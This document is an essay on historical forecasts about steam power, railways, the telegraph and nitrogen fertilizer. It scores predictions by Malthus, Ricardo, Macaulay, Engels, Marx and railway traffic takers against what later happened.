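# How well contemporaries foresaw the effects of steam, the telegraph and synthetic fertilizer

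## The three technologies and how an old forecast can be scored

Steam power, the electric telegraph and fertilizer made from atmospheric nitrogen spread between the early eighteenth century and the First World War. People who watched them spread made many predictions about wages and profits, how long the coal or the wheat would last, and whether wars would become rarer or worse. Enough time has passed to check most of those predictions. Comparing them with what happened gives some idea of how well people can foresee the effects of a new technology, and which effects they tend to miss.

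### Steam engines, railways and steamships

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to move a piston. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of the early 1710s, steam filled a cylinder and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum, so the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of coal, so most early buyers were owners of mines that needed pumping, above all coal mines, where fuel was cheap. In the late 1760s James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which saved much of the fuel. By the 1780s engine builders had worked out how to turn a wheel steadily enough to drive a mill. Historians have traced about 2,200 engines built in Britain before 1801.

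Historians still dispute how fast stationary engines (those fixed in one place, in a mine or factory) spread after that. Many economic historians hold that few businesses outside cotton and mining used them before about 1870, because water and wind remained cheap. Bottomley (2025), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, compiled a census of power installations in Suffolk and found far more steam than that view allows, especially in manufacturing. One county can't settle the national total, but scores for old forecasts may have to change as historians revise the record. For example, a writer of 1830 who expected steam in every workshop would look more accurate in light of Bottomley's count.

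Locomotives needed a smaller, high-pressure engine, which Richard Trevithick developed at the end of the 1790s. His 1804 locomotive ran well enough but kept breaking the cast-iron rails. *Girdling the Globe, Networking the World* (Karagöl 2013), a study of how the Victorian press wrote about transport and communication, dates the first railway for public transport to 1825. The Liverpool and Manchester line, which opened in September 1830, was the first to combine locomotives, double track and a timetable. It cut the journey from four and a half hours by stagecoach to about two. Britain had 1,600 miles of railway in 1842 and a little over 6,000 in 1850.

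Robert Fulton's steamboat *Clermont* made money on American waters from 1807, but it was another thirty years before ships crossed the Atlantic under steam alone, largely because early engines burned so much coal that a ship could hardly carry enough. The *Sirius* and the *Great Western* made the crossing in 1838. The *Great Western* took a little over 15 days, compared with about 38 for a westbound sailing packet. Regular steam services began in 1840, though sailing ships kept an important share of North Atlantic traffic into the 1860s.

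### The telegraph

Before the electric telegraph, news generally moved at the speed of whoever carried it. France had a chain of towers with movable arms that relayed signals by sight, but they could not be used at night or in fog. An electric telegraph sends coded pulses of current along a wire. William Fothergill Cooke and Charles Wheatstone opened a 13-mile line beside the Great Western Railway in July 1839, and Samuel Morse opened one between Washington and Baltimore in May 1844.

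Seawater conducts electricity, so an underwater wire needs good insulation. Gutta-percha, a tree latex, provided it, and in 1851 the brothers John and Jacob Brett laid a working cable across the Channel. American Heritage's *Laying the First Transatlantic Cable* recounts that Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting to President Buchanan in 1858 took 16 hours to transmit, and that the cable failed within weeks. Another Atlantic cable snapped while being laid in 1865. A replacement worked in 1866, and soon afterwards the engineers recovered the lost cable and completed it too. The start of the Atlantic telegraph can therefore be dated to either 1858 or 1866, and a forecast made during the 1858 celebrations concerned a link that was about to fail. India got a reliable line a few years after the Atlantic did. A letter from Calcutta took five to six weeks to reach England in the late 1850s, while a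 telegram took about five hours by 1870.

### Nitrogen for the fields

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but most plants can't use it until something has "fixed" it, or combined it into compounds such as ammonia or nitrates. Bacteria on the roots of clover and beans do this, and for millennia farmers relied on those crops and on manure. Melillo's *The First Green Revolution* reports that Peru exported more than 12.6 million metric tons of guano, or dried seabird droppings, between 1840 and 1878. Indentured Chinese laborers dug much of it in deadly conditions. When the guano dwindled in the late 1870s, buyers turned to sodium nitrate from the Atacama Desert, which explosives makers also needed. Chile gained control of that supply in a war of 1879–83, according to the history magazine Distillations. Travis's *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry,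 and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (2015) reports that Chilean nitrate supplied two-thirds of the world's fixed nitrogen fertilizer until 1914.

Several chemists tried to do without Chile by fixing nitrogen from the air. A Norwegian firm passed air through an electric arc and was selling the product in quantity by 1907, but the method needed enormous amounts of cheap electricity. The German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen instead:

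N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Because this reaction gives off heat, the ammonia breaks up again at high temperatures, but at low temperatures it forms too slowly to be useful. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol overcame this with a pressure of about 200 atmospheres, a catalyst of the rare metal osmium, and a loop that drew off the ammonia and sent the unreacted gas back through. In July 1909, at Karlsruhe, their apparatus, less than a meter high, dripped liquid ammonia in front of visitors from the chemical company BASF. Carl Bosch's team at BASF then ran over two thousand tests to find a cheaper catalyst and redesigned the steel vessel, which hydrogen had been making brittle. The works at Oppau began production by this method, known as the Haber–Bosch process, on 9 September 1913 at twenty tons a day.

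Synthetic nitrogen is a twentieth-century industry, but the best-known forecast about it, William Crookes's warning that wheat would run short without it, dates from 1898. Most people who made predictions about steam or the telegraph could look at a working machine, but Crookes was calling for a process that did not yet exist. As late as 1905, even Haber thought the electric arc was the most promising way to fix nitrogen.

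### Four tests

Suppose that in 1840 a writer for a newspaper in a small English town predicted that the new railway would halve the price of coal there within ten years, because trains would bring it from the pits more cheaply than canal boats did. Scoring this forecast means checking whether the writer got the direction, size, date and cause of the change right.

Suppose that by 1850 the price of coal had fallen by a third. The forecast is right about the direction and about right on the date, since a substantial fall came within the ten years, but the predicted fall was too large. Now suppose that the trains carried hardly any coal to the town, and that the price fell because the canal company, afraid of losing its customers, had cut its tolls. The forecast is then wrong about the cause, although the railway did bring the price down indirectly. An indirect effect comes from how people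 respond to a technology, not from its first use.

A forecast should be scored on its reasoning as well as its outcome, because somebody who was right by accident gives no grounds for trusting their next prediction. In the survey *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts*, the economic historian Engerman (2005) finds it hard to grade W. S. Jevons's 1865 warning that limited coal would check Britain's progress, because Jevons came close on the timing of Britain's relative decline but gave the wrong reasons for it.

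The tests work only on a forecast definite enough for later facts to show it right or wrong. The chemist Justus von Liebig wrote in 1840, in a passage Melillo quotes, that "a time will come" when farmers would manure their fields with substances from chemical factories. He was right about the direction, and for phosphates he was right almost at once, since John Bennett Lawes patented a process for treating bones with acid in 1843. But Liebig gave no date or quantity, and the passage mentions potash and phosphates, not nitrogen, so it earns credit only for direction. The economist Thomas Chalmers left even less to check. He held that every country has its limits, but added that the time for reaching them might be "indefinitely distant, and indeed may never come", so no event could prove him wrong.

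Scoring a conditional forecast, which says what will happen if something else does, requires first checking whether the condition held. When the first steamers crossed the Atlantic in 1838, the *Liverpool Times* wrote that the saving of time "cannot fail to produce an immense effect" on dealings between the continents, provided that the experiment proved profitable and regular lines followed. Regular lines did follow, but Karagöl describes the early ocean steamers as unprofitable, so for some years only half the condition held. If the condition fails outright, the forecast cannot be tested. Abraham Lincoln said in 1858 that ending slavery in the most peaceful way would take at least a hundred years. Slavery ended seven years later, through war, so nobody can know whether his figure for the peaceful case was right.

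Readers also drop the conditions attached to a forecast. Engerman gives the example of Herbert Hoover, who wrote in 1929 that America had only touched the fringe of its potential, but that continued prosperity depended on keeping the economy in balance. The *New York World* left out that condition in its headline, "Prosperity Only Dawning".

Promoters' claims are a separate difficulty, because a company selling shares in a railway or a cable has an incentive to overstate traffic and understate costs. Engerman notes that backers of public works often set the first cost estimates low on purpose, to get the project past the politicians. One can still score such numbers against the outcome, but they are poor evidence of what informed people believed. Some estimates that appear to be purely geological have the same problem. Around 1900, estimates of how long Chile's nitrate would last ran from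 two decades to half a century, while the nitrate industry said more than a century. The Berlin chemist Otto Witt, who warned in 1905 that shortages would begin by the mid-1920s, had been a consultant to the inventors of the Norwegian arc process, which made a competing product. Such interests don't make an estimate wrong, but they make the likely direction of any error easy to guess.

### Which forecasts survive

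The old predictions that people still quote are a poor sample of those made, because, as Engerman observes, failed forecasts attract attention and hardly anyone remarks on correct ones. People still quote Thomas Jefferson, for example, who called the Erie Canal "little short of madness" in 1808. In 1822, with the canal nearly finished, he still thought New York was a century too early.

Strikingly accurate forecasts also survive, and they make forecasters look more skilled than they were. When enough people make forecasts on the same question, somebody will very probably be right. Engerman points out that after a big move in the stock market, the *New York Times* generally interviews the guru who predicted it, but seldom the same guru twice. A single famous success is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many other forecasts the same person made.

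Some of the best stories are also false. Engerman's paper closes with the Gershwin song "They All Laughed", in which people laugh at Columbus for saying the world is round. Educated Europeans already knew it was round. Columbus's critics objected to his estimate of the distance to Asia, and they were right. Historians also doubt a much-quoted minute in which the British Admiralty resolves to discourage steam vessels.

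Genuine quotations can also mislead if later writers pick only the vivid ones. Karagöl criticizes the usual accounts for portraying the Victorians as either naive believers in progress or terrified of their own machines, and finds more careful and mixed opinions in newspapers and magazines from 1838 to 1871. The press is itself a narrow sample, since it mostly printed the views of the educated. Modern studies that score many forecasts at once, including dull ones, are less selective, but they too are limited to what somebody wrote down.

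### Why forecasts fail

One of the five reasons Engerman lists is a wrong or incomplete model, which may get the main effect right and still miss the side effects. The Mont Cenis railway tunnel under the Alps is a small example of an incomplete model. Work began in 1857 with hand tools and gunpowder, and in the mid-1860s people expected it to take about ten more years. Relying on that estimate, a British company built a railway over the top of the pass, under a concession that required it to close once the tunnel was ready. The line opened in June 1868. Pneumatic drills and dynamite had meanwhile sped up the digging, and the tunnel opened in 1871. The estimate assumed that the economy and its technology would stay as they were apart from the one new project, an assumption that may be called a static baseline.

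Shocks can also make a forecast wrong. In January 1861 the slave traders Betts and Gregory of Richmond told their customers that the market was active and tending upward. The Civil War began in April. Engerman asks whether anyone could have foreseen such a shock, and whether a forecaster could at least allow for how people would adjust to it. The two questions seem to differ considerably in difficulty.

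A forecast may also fail because its data are bad. Surveyors on Napoleon's Egyptian expedition wrongly found a large difference in level between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean, and for years people reasonably concluded from this measurement that a direct canal at Suez was impractical.

Engerman's fourth reason is that many forecasts are arguments in a policy debate. The speaker may believe the prediction or may only be using it to persuade, and later readers will find it hard to tell which. *The Times* wrote in 1862 that competition might destroy a Suez canal "before it had been open a month", since a railway down the Euphrates valley would be quicker. The British government opposed the canal because it feared losing its hold on the route to India. The canal opened in 1869 and became the main sea route to the East, and the British never built the Euphrates railway.

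Engerman thinks people neglect the last reason, which is that forecasters compare the present with some final state and leave out how long it takes to get there. Thomas Malthus, who argued that food supply would limit population, wrote in 1803 that British growth would slow in three or four decades. After the 1821 census he said the slowdown was a century away, without changing his theory. Timing also mattered in the British debates over the slave trade, where some argued that Parliament did not need to legislate against slavery itself because slavery would soon die out once the trade stopped. William Wilberforce and the prime minister, William Pitt, calculated from the ratio of land to labor in Jamaica that this would take between 220 and 250 years.

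## Steam power, wages and economic growth

Most leading British economists of the early nineteenth century expected growth to stop, even though steam power was spreading around them. In 1803 Malthus expected the check on Britain's population to come in three or four decades. Engerman notes that the 1817 edition of Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* repeated this estimate, so the expected date was now fourteen years later. After the 1821 census, Malthus put the check a century ahead. The population was growing slightly faster than before, but he gave more weight to a fall in the marriage rate.

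According to later censuses, the population of England and Wales grew by 18 percent in the 1810s, 12 percent in the 1850s, 14 percent in the 1870s and 5 percent in the 1910s. Growth had eased by the middle of the nineteenth century, not long after Malthus's first date, and it fell sharply about a hundred years after 1821. But he had the cause wrong, so judging his second forecast by its date alone would make it look much more accurate than it was. By the 1910s an hour's wages bought far more food than in his day, and growth fell because of the First World War and because couples were having fewer children.

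### The case for expecting a limit

Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all concluded that growth would eventually stop, with wages low. The historian E. A. Wrigley thinks they reasoned soundly about an economy that depended on plants. Land supplied its food, wool, timber, leather and firewood, and the oats that fed its horses. Since the amount of land was fixed, a growing population had to farm worse soil or work the good soil harder, and each extra worker added less than the one before. Britain escaped this limit because it was coming to depend on coal, which took up hardly any farmland.

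The evidence supports Wrigley's account of the past. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year, which left about 35 percent more people than the old limit allowed. If the earlier relationship between population and wages had held, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by about 12 percent.

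Malthus's rule no longer held even while he was still defending it, although nobody in 1820 had good enough wage and price records to show this. Ricardo's theory was failing too. It implied that landlords would take a growing share of national income as food became harder to produce. In the estimates Crafts uses, the landlords' share fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 16 percent in 1820 and under 9 percent in 1860.

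Wrigley's defense is less convincing about coal. By the time Ricardo died in 1823, Londoners had been heating their houses with coal for two centuries, and Newcomen's engine was more than a hundred years old. The economists knew about such improvements but thought they would only postpone the limit. They did not expect another resource to keep substituting for land. Many railway investors later assumed a similarly unchanging baseline, and Jevons applied the argument about land to coal.

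### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo wrote about machinery in general, not just steam engines. For most of his career he thought labor-saving machines benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people changed jobs. If stocking makers could produce four times as many stockings with the same labor, but buyers wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and he expected its owners to hire people to make something else. Wages would not fall, and goods would get cheaper.

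In 1821 Ricardo withdrew this view as far as workers were concerned. In "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he argued that the capital might no longer be there to pay wages. His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who both farms and manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools, and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which support the workers for a year. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead of doing their usual jobs.

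| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In an ordinary year the capitalist takes £2,000 of the £15,000 as profit and has £13,000 left to employ the same workers again. In the year the machine is built, workers produce only £7,500 of food and necessities, so after the same £2,000 of profit, £5,500 remains for next year's wages. The capitalist still owns £20,000, but £7,500 of it is now a machine, which cannot be used to pay wages. The wage fund has shrunk by nearly three-fifths and does not recover, because from then on the smaller workforce and the machine together produce just enough to replace the £5,500 and yield the usual profit. Total output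 has halved, but the capitalist has no reason to object because the value of the capital and the profit on it are unchanged.

Ricardo did not predict that this would happen to Britain. His example assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he said that real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded from new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more, which would soon restore the demand for labor and then increase it. In the long run, he thought a growing share of capital would go into machines, so the demand for labor would grow more slowly than capital. He opposed discouraging machinery because the capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

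The severe case requires total output to fall, but by Crafts's figures British output grew by 1.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. The milder forecast did well, since total pay grew more slowly than capital between 1830 and 1860, even with the rise in wages. Over those years the capital stock grew by 2.9 percent a year and the amount of labor employed by 1.3 percent.

Other economists treated Ricardo's case as an exception. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior argued that machinery could lower the general level of wages in only two situations. One was Ricardo's, in which people build machines instead of making goods for workers. The other was a machine that consumed more of those goods than it produced. Ricardo had discussed a similar case, in which a farmer finds it profitable to feed horses with the food that used to support fifty men.

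Historians are not sure why Ricardo changed his mind. John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and he had rejected it. As late as 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that events in the cotton industry probably persuaded him. Machines had taken over spinning in the late eighteenth century, and the plentiful, cheap yarn they produced had created well-paid work for people weaving on handlooms at home. Many economists of the day concluded that displaced workers would always find new work this easily. But the weavers' pay then fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and served on its committee on the Poor Laws, so he would have known how many workers could not live on their wages.

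This seems plausible to me only in part where the machines are concerned.

 

Much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before power looms were common. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and about 240,000 handloom weavers, and the number of weavers was still rising. Weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers to the trade would have pushed pay down even without power looms. Most of the harm from power looms came later, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

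### British wages before and after 1840

In the series Crafts uses, average real earnings rose by only 14 percent between 1770 and 1830, so someone who started work in 1780 could have retired without noticing much improvement. Earnings then rose by 35 percent over the next thirty years, growing fastest in the 1840s.

Historians dispute how slowly real earnings grew at first, because they use different records of pay and different measures of the cost of living. Charles Feinstein estimates that real earnings rose by 12 percent between 1780 and 1840, Robert Allen by 18 percent, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf by 35 percent, and Gregory Clark by 46.5 percent. Output per worker rose by about 38 percent over the same period, so earnings fell well behind output on the two lowest estimates but grew faster than output on Clark's.

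They also disagree about who got the gains. Allen calculated that labor's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860. Crafts accepts Allen's earnings series but objects to this use of it. Cotton cloth and other manufactures were getting cheaper much faster than the food and rent workers paid for. An employer's wage bill could therefore rise relative to the value of what the workers made, even though their pay bought little more. Measured against the value of output, labor's share rose slightly, to 60 percent in 1860. The share of profits grew from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but most of that increase came from landlords' share.

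### How late steam raised productivity

Steam had done little for the British economy when most of these forecasts appeared. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimated steam's contribution by adding two effects. The first was the increase in engines and railways per worker, weighted by the share of national income that this equipment earned. The second was that steam power and rail transport became cheaper to supply, which freed resources for other uses. The table gives a later version of these results, from Crafts (2020).

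| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent of 1769. Early engines were too expensive to run. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in a Newcomen engine took 12.5 in Watt's, about 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only around 1830.

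Bottomley's count of engines in Suffolk suggests that the early figures may be too low. But even if Britain had twice as much steam power in 1830 as Crafts assumed, steam's contribution before then would still be only about a twentieth of a percentage point a year. The estimates leave out indirect gains, such as those from larger factories in bigger towns, which Crafts thinks mattered mainly after 1850. They also leave out coal burned for heat in houses, kilns and ironworks, so coal may have eased the limits set by land, as Wrigley argues, well before the steam engine did much for productivity.

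### Southey and Macaulay on the future

In 1829 the Poet Laureate, Robert Southey, published a book of dialogues with the ghost of Sir Thomas More. Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked it the next year in a review that Econlib reprints. As Macaulay quotes him, Southey thought that manufacturing concentrated wealth, with great capitalists eating up small ones "like pikes in a fish-pond". He believed the English had been happiest just before the Reformation. He also thought that by all outward signs the country was heading for destruction, but he trusted God to prevent it, which makes the forecast hard to judge. His claim about small capitalists is easier to check. Lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families between 1798 and 1846, so small capitalists were becoming more numerous.

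Macaulay replied with a picture of Britain in 1930. He introduced it with "if we were to prophesy" and added "We prophesy nothing", but he plainly thought such a future likely.

| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million, counting all of Ireland |
| People better fed, clad and lodged | Right. Average income was about three times as high |
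| Sussex and Huntingdonshire richer than the West Riding of Yorkshire in 1830 | Almost certainly right, given the national rise |
| Rich cultivation to the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | Wrong. Britain imported much of its food instead |
| Machines on "principles yet undiscovered" in every house | Right in kind, but early. About a third of homes had electricity |
| No highways but railroads, no travel but by steam | Wrong. Britain had over two million motor vehicles |
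| The debt of 1830 a trifle, payable in a year or two | Roughly right. It equaled about one year's government revenue in 1930 |

Economic growth did shrink the debt Macaulay was writing about, which was around £800 million in his day. But the First World War left Britain with a new debt about nine times as large, which nobody in 1930 thought trifling.

A later post at Econlib calls Macaulay's predictions "very good", even allowing for the Depression. That is fair for population and living standards. He went wrong when he assumed that a technology or practice of 1830 would become universal, as with steam travel and hillside farming, and did better when he didn't specify how a change would come about. Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind electric generators in 1831, a year after Macaulay's review appeared.

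Macaulay extrapolated, but he checked his reasoning against an earlier period. He asked what Parliament would have thought in 1720 of a description of England in 1830, with its wealth, its lower death rate and its coaches from London to York in twenty-four hours. He wrote that Parliament would not have believed the prediction, though it would have been true. He also listed the statesmen since 1640 who declared that the next increase in taxes or debt would ruin the country. He admitted that none of this could prove the pessimists of 1830 wrong.

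He was less accurate about his own time. He doubted that workers in any great nation of the Old World had ever been more comfortable than English workers of the previous thirty years. Real earnings had risen by less than 5 percent in that time, and handloom weavers had lost most of their income.

### Engels and the English revolution

Friedrich Engels was twenty-four when he published his forecast of an English revolution in *Condition of the Working Class in England*, after studying workers' lives in England for twenty-one months. He expected a commercial crisis in 1846 or 1847 that would probably bring the repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and the enactment of the People's Charter, which demanded votes for working men. Another crisis would follow in about 1852 or 1853. By then, unless the middle class changed course, the people would have had enough, and the war of the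 poor against the rich would be "the bloodiest ever waged". He thought these conclusions certain, and wrote that "Prophecy is nowhere so easy as in England". The surgeon Peter Gaskell had also despaired of a peaceful outcome, in 1833.

Engels correctly predicted the repeal of the Corn Laws, in 1846, and a crisis, in 1847. But the Charter did not pass, the Chartist movement collapsed in 1848, and the next major crisis came in 1857, without a revolution. Real earnings rose by 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, so he had predicted a revolution just as wages were starting to improve. The figures for 1798 to 1846 show that he was also wrong to claim that the lower middle class was sinking into the proletariat.

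Engels assessed his own predictions in an 1892 preface to the English edition of *The Condition of the Working Class in England*. He attributed his prophecy of revolution to "youthful ardour". He had expected a crisis every five years, the apparent pattern from 1825 to 1842, but the interval turned out to be about ten. He also acknowledged that he had not foreseen two changes. The cost of disputes to large firms had helped persuade manufacturers to accept factory laws and trade unions, and two later Reform Acts had given many working men the vote. He added that the output of 1850 to 1870 made the earlier achievements of steam seem trivial, which agrees with Crafts's dates.

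Engels claimed credit for predicting American competition. In 1845 he had written that, if conditions stayed the same, American industry would inevitably defeat English industry within twenty years and leave most English workers permanently unemployed. By 1892 American competition was serious, and he conceded only that he had made the period too short. But he had also been wrong about its effect on workers. He still held that most of them, apart from factory hands and members of the strong unions, were as badly off as ever, which is hard to believe given the rise in average real earnings.

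### Marx on Indian railways

India's first passenger railway opened in April 1853. That July, in *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, Marx predicted that a national network would industrialize the country. He wrote that British mill owners wanted railways only to get cotton and other raw materials out cheaply. But a country with coal and iron, he argued, could not run a large network without workshops to maintain it, and machinery would spread from there to other trades. The railways would become "truly the forerunner of modern industry", and modern industry would dissolve the hereditary division of labor on which caste rested. Marx also expected railways to reduce local famines, and the journey from England to take eight days by rail and steamship.

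*Railroads of the Raj* (2018), by the economist Dave Donaldson, studied Indian districts between 1870 and 1930 and found that railways cut the cost of moving goods and narrowed price differences between regions. When a line reached a district, real farm income there rose by about 16 percent. Proposed lines that were never built had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the railways went to districts that were about to prosper anyway.

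Marx was partly right about famine. Donaldson and Robin Burgess found that failed rains were much less likely to cause famine once a district had a railway, although famines still killed millions of people in the 1870s and 1890s. Marx expected railways to help mainly because their builders would dig water tanks for irrigation along the lines, but trade seems to have mattered more. He had quoted evidence for this himself, in testimony that grain had sold for about ten times as much in Poona, where people were starving, as in Khandesh, because the roads between them were impassable.

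Industry came to India much more slowly than Marx implied. Bombay had cotton mills from the 1850s and India had a large steelworks before the First World War, but about seven in ten Indian workers were still in farming at independence in 1947. Marx assumed that a railway had to get its equipment from local industry, but a colonial railway could import it, and India's railways went on buying most of their locomotives from Britain. Steamers and trains never achieved the eight-day journey he predicted, though Imperial Airways ran a seven-day service from London to Karachi in 1929.

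Marx wrote that Indians would not enjoy the benefits until workers took power in Britain or Indians threw off British rule. The rise in farm incomes that Donaldson found under British rule counts against this, but average income in India as a whole grew very little before independence. Marx's forecast about caste failed more clearly, since most Indians still marry within their caste after well over a century of modern industry.

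## Railway traffic, costs and profits

Early arguments about railways were often about speed. In 1825 the *Quarterly Review* discussed a proposed line from London to Woolwich whose backers talked of eighteen or twenty miles an hour. The reviewer thought the people of Woolwich would as soon "be fired off upon one of Congreve's ricochet rockets" as travel at that speed. He supported the planned Liverpool and Manchester Railway, but he wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. A barrister for the canal companies, whose speech *The Spectator* printed in 1852, mocked the promoters for promising twelve miles an hour and then lowering the figure to five. Both men were judging by the engines of the day. In December 1829 *The Spectator* reported that a locomotive had reached 32 miles an hour in trials.

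Opponents and supporters also agreed that railways would reduce the number of horses. Opponents feared for fox hunting and the cavalry, while supporters said that the land that fed one horse could feed eight people. Both sides were wrong, because people and goods still had to get to the station, and growing trade created more work for horses. Few people foresaw this indirect effect.

Forecasts of railway costs and earnings are easier to check, because promoters had to give Parliament figures. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), compared many of these figures with the lines' actual results.

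### How traffic takers made their estimates

A railway company needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. During the boom of the mid-1830s, Parliament told its committees to check that each line would earn a profit, because it did not want companies to dig up private land and then abandon the work. Promoters therefore hired traffic takers, who counted road traffic and used the counts to estimate what a railway would carry and earn.

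Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised this method of estimating traffic for the line's hearings in 1832. Observers stood at points along the roads day and night for about two weeks and counted the coaches. The traffic taker assumed a typical load, such as ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach, then doubled the total to allow for people attracted by a faster, cheaper journey. He usually assumed a fare of two old pence a mile (240 to the pound). For goods, he counted only what already went by road in the railway's direction, priced it at the lower railway rates and assumed no growth in volume.

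If 200 people a day traveled by coach along the route of a planned 50-mile railway, the traffic taker would expect 400 to go by train. If they all went the whole way at two pence a mile, they would pay about £167 a day, or £61,000 a year. He would then add goods revenue and subtract working expenses, often put at a third of revenue. Dividing the remainder by the engineer's estimate of the building cost gave the expected rate of profit.

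The evidence that traffic would double came from just two railways. Between Liverpool and Manchester, about 450 people a day had gone by coach, and up to 1,200 went by train. Between Stockton and Darlington, horse-drawn coaches on rails carrying 80 to 100 passengers a day had replaced a coach carrying three or four. The London and Birmingham's promoters presented doubling as a cautious estimate from these figures. Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. The allowance for working expenses rested on even less evidence. The engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway admitted that it was hard to form a correct opinion, and chose a third mainly because other companies had done so.

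Traffic takers expected traffic to double within a year or so of a line's opening, and assumed it would then stay level permanently.

The reputation of the 1830s traffic forecasts later suffered. In 1868 the railway manager Edward Watkin made a conference audience laugh with the story of a traffic taker who had counted the sheep at a Wiltshire fair, assumed the same number for every day of the year, and then doubled or trebled it. By that estimate, the line would pay 15 percent from sheep alone. The forecasts of the 1830s were much better than this one.

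### Six railways in 1836 and 1843

The historian M. C. Reed compared six companies' 1836 estimates with their 1843 results. The six accounted for about a sixth of the capital invested in British railways. Odlyzko gives the following totals.

| | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | £5,687,000 | £11,597,000 | 204% |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 90% |
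| Goods revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 66% |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £841,000 | 80% |
| Working expenses | £461,000 | £320,000 | 70% |
| Profit | £585,000 | £520,000 | 89% |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | 44% |

Investors got less than half the promised rate of profit, almost entirely because the lines cost more to build than the engineers had estimated. At the estimated cost, the profit of 1843 would have been a 9.1 percent return. Some of the overrun was predictable, since promoters routinely left out large expenses that people in the business knew to expect.

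The revenue forecasts look even more accurate by 1845. Revenue per mile on British railways as a whole rose by 13.5 percent between 1843 and 1845, and the same increase would have brought these six lines to about 91 percent of their estimates. The Birmingham and Gloucester did worst in 1843, earning only 60 percent of its estimate, but its connecting line to Bristol had not yet opened. When that line opened, the Birmingham and Gloucester's traffic rose by 67 percent. Odlyzko notes that modern planners, with far better data, seldom forecast demand for a large transport project so accurately.

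### Why the revenue forecasts came close

The traffic takers forecast passenger revenue nearly correctly but got most of its components wrong. The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway is the best documented case.

| | 1838 estimate, for half a year | First half of 1843 | Result as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 170,711 | 256,108 | 150% |
| Average trip | 29 miles | 23.3 miles | 80% |
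| Average fare per mile | 2 pence | 1.31 pence | 66% |
| Passenger revenue (the three multiplied) | £41,300 | £32,600 | 79% |

One and a half times as many passengers as expected used the line, but they made shorter trips and paid less per mile. The errors were connected, because lower fares attracted more passengers. Odlyzko says the errors canceled almost exactly, but on these figures they still left revenue about a fifth short in early 1843. Continuing growth, which traffic takers had assumed would not happen, made up most of the difference. In 1844–45 the line's total revenue was £117,420, only 7 percent below the estimate.

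The London and South Western Railway, which ran from London to Southampton, had a similar history. Its promoters told Parliament to expect £344,000 a year. The line took £267,000 in 1841, 22 percent below the forecast, and £350,000 in 1845. Because the forecast was a fixed annual sum and revenue was rising, revenue was bound to reach it eventually, and happened to do so just as the public was deciding whether to invest in more railways. By the four tests, the traffic takers of the 1830s were right about direction and close on size, but they expected these sums several years too early and for partly different reasons.

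Most other lines charged closer to two pence a mile, but their passengers' trips were often little more than half as long as expected.

### The Railway Mania

Hardly anyone in the 1840s said that the revenue forecasts had been about right. Both supporters and critics of the railways repeated that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". The directors of the Birmingham and Gloucester used the phrase after opening only part of their line. It was true of the number of passengers, which companies liked to quote in their reports, but not of the money passengers paid.

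Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer who also made a famous mistake about Atlantic steamships, estimated how much railways would increase passenger traffic. In a book with a preface dated December 1835, he advised investors to expect a railway to double the number of coach passengers. In the next edition, six months later, he said it would treble. That August he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that the increase was fourfold. Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data, but within a week the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway, on the other side of the country, had put his figure in a printed report. Investors reasoned that if Parliament's rules allowed only for doubling and traffic quadrupled, the official estimate of profit was a minimum.

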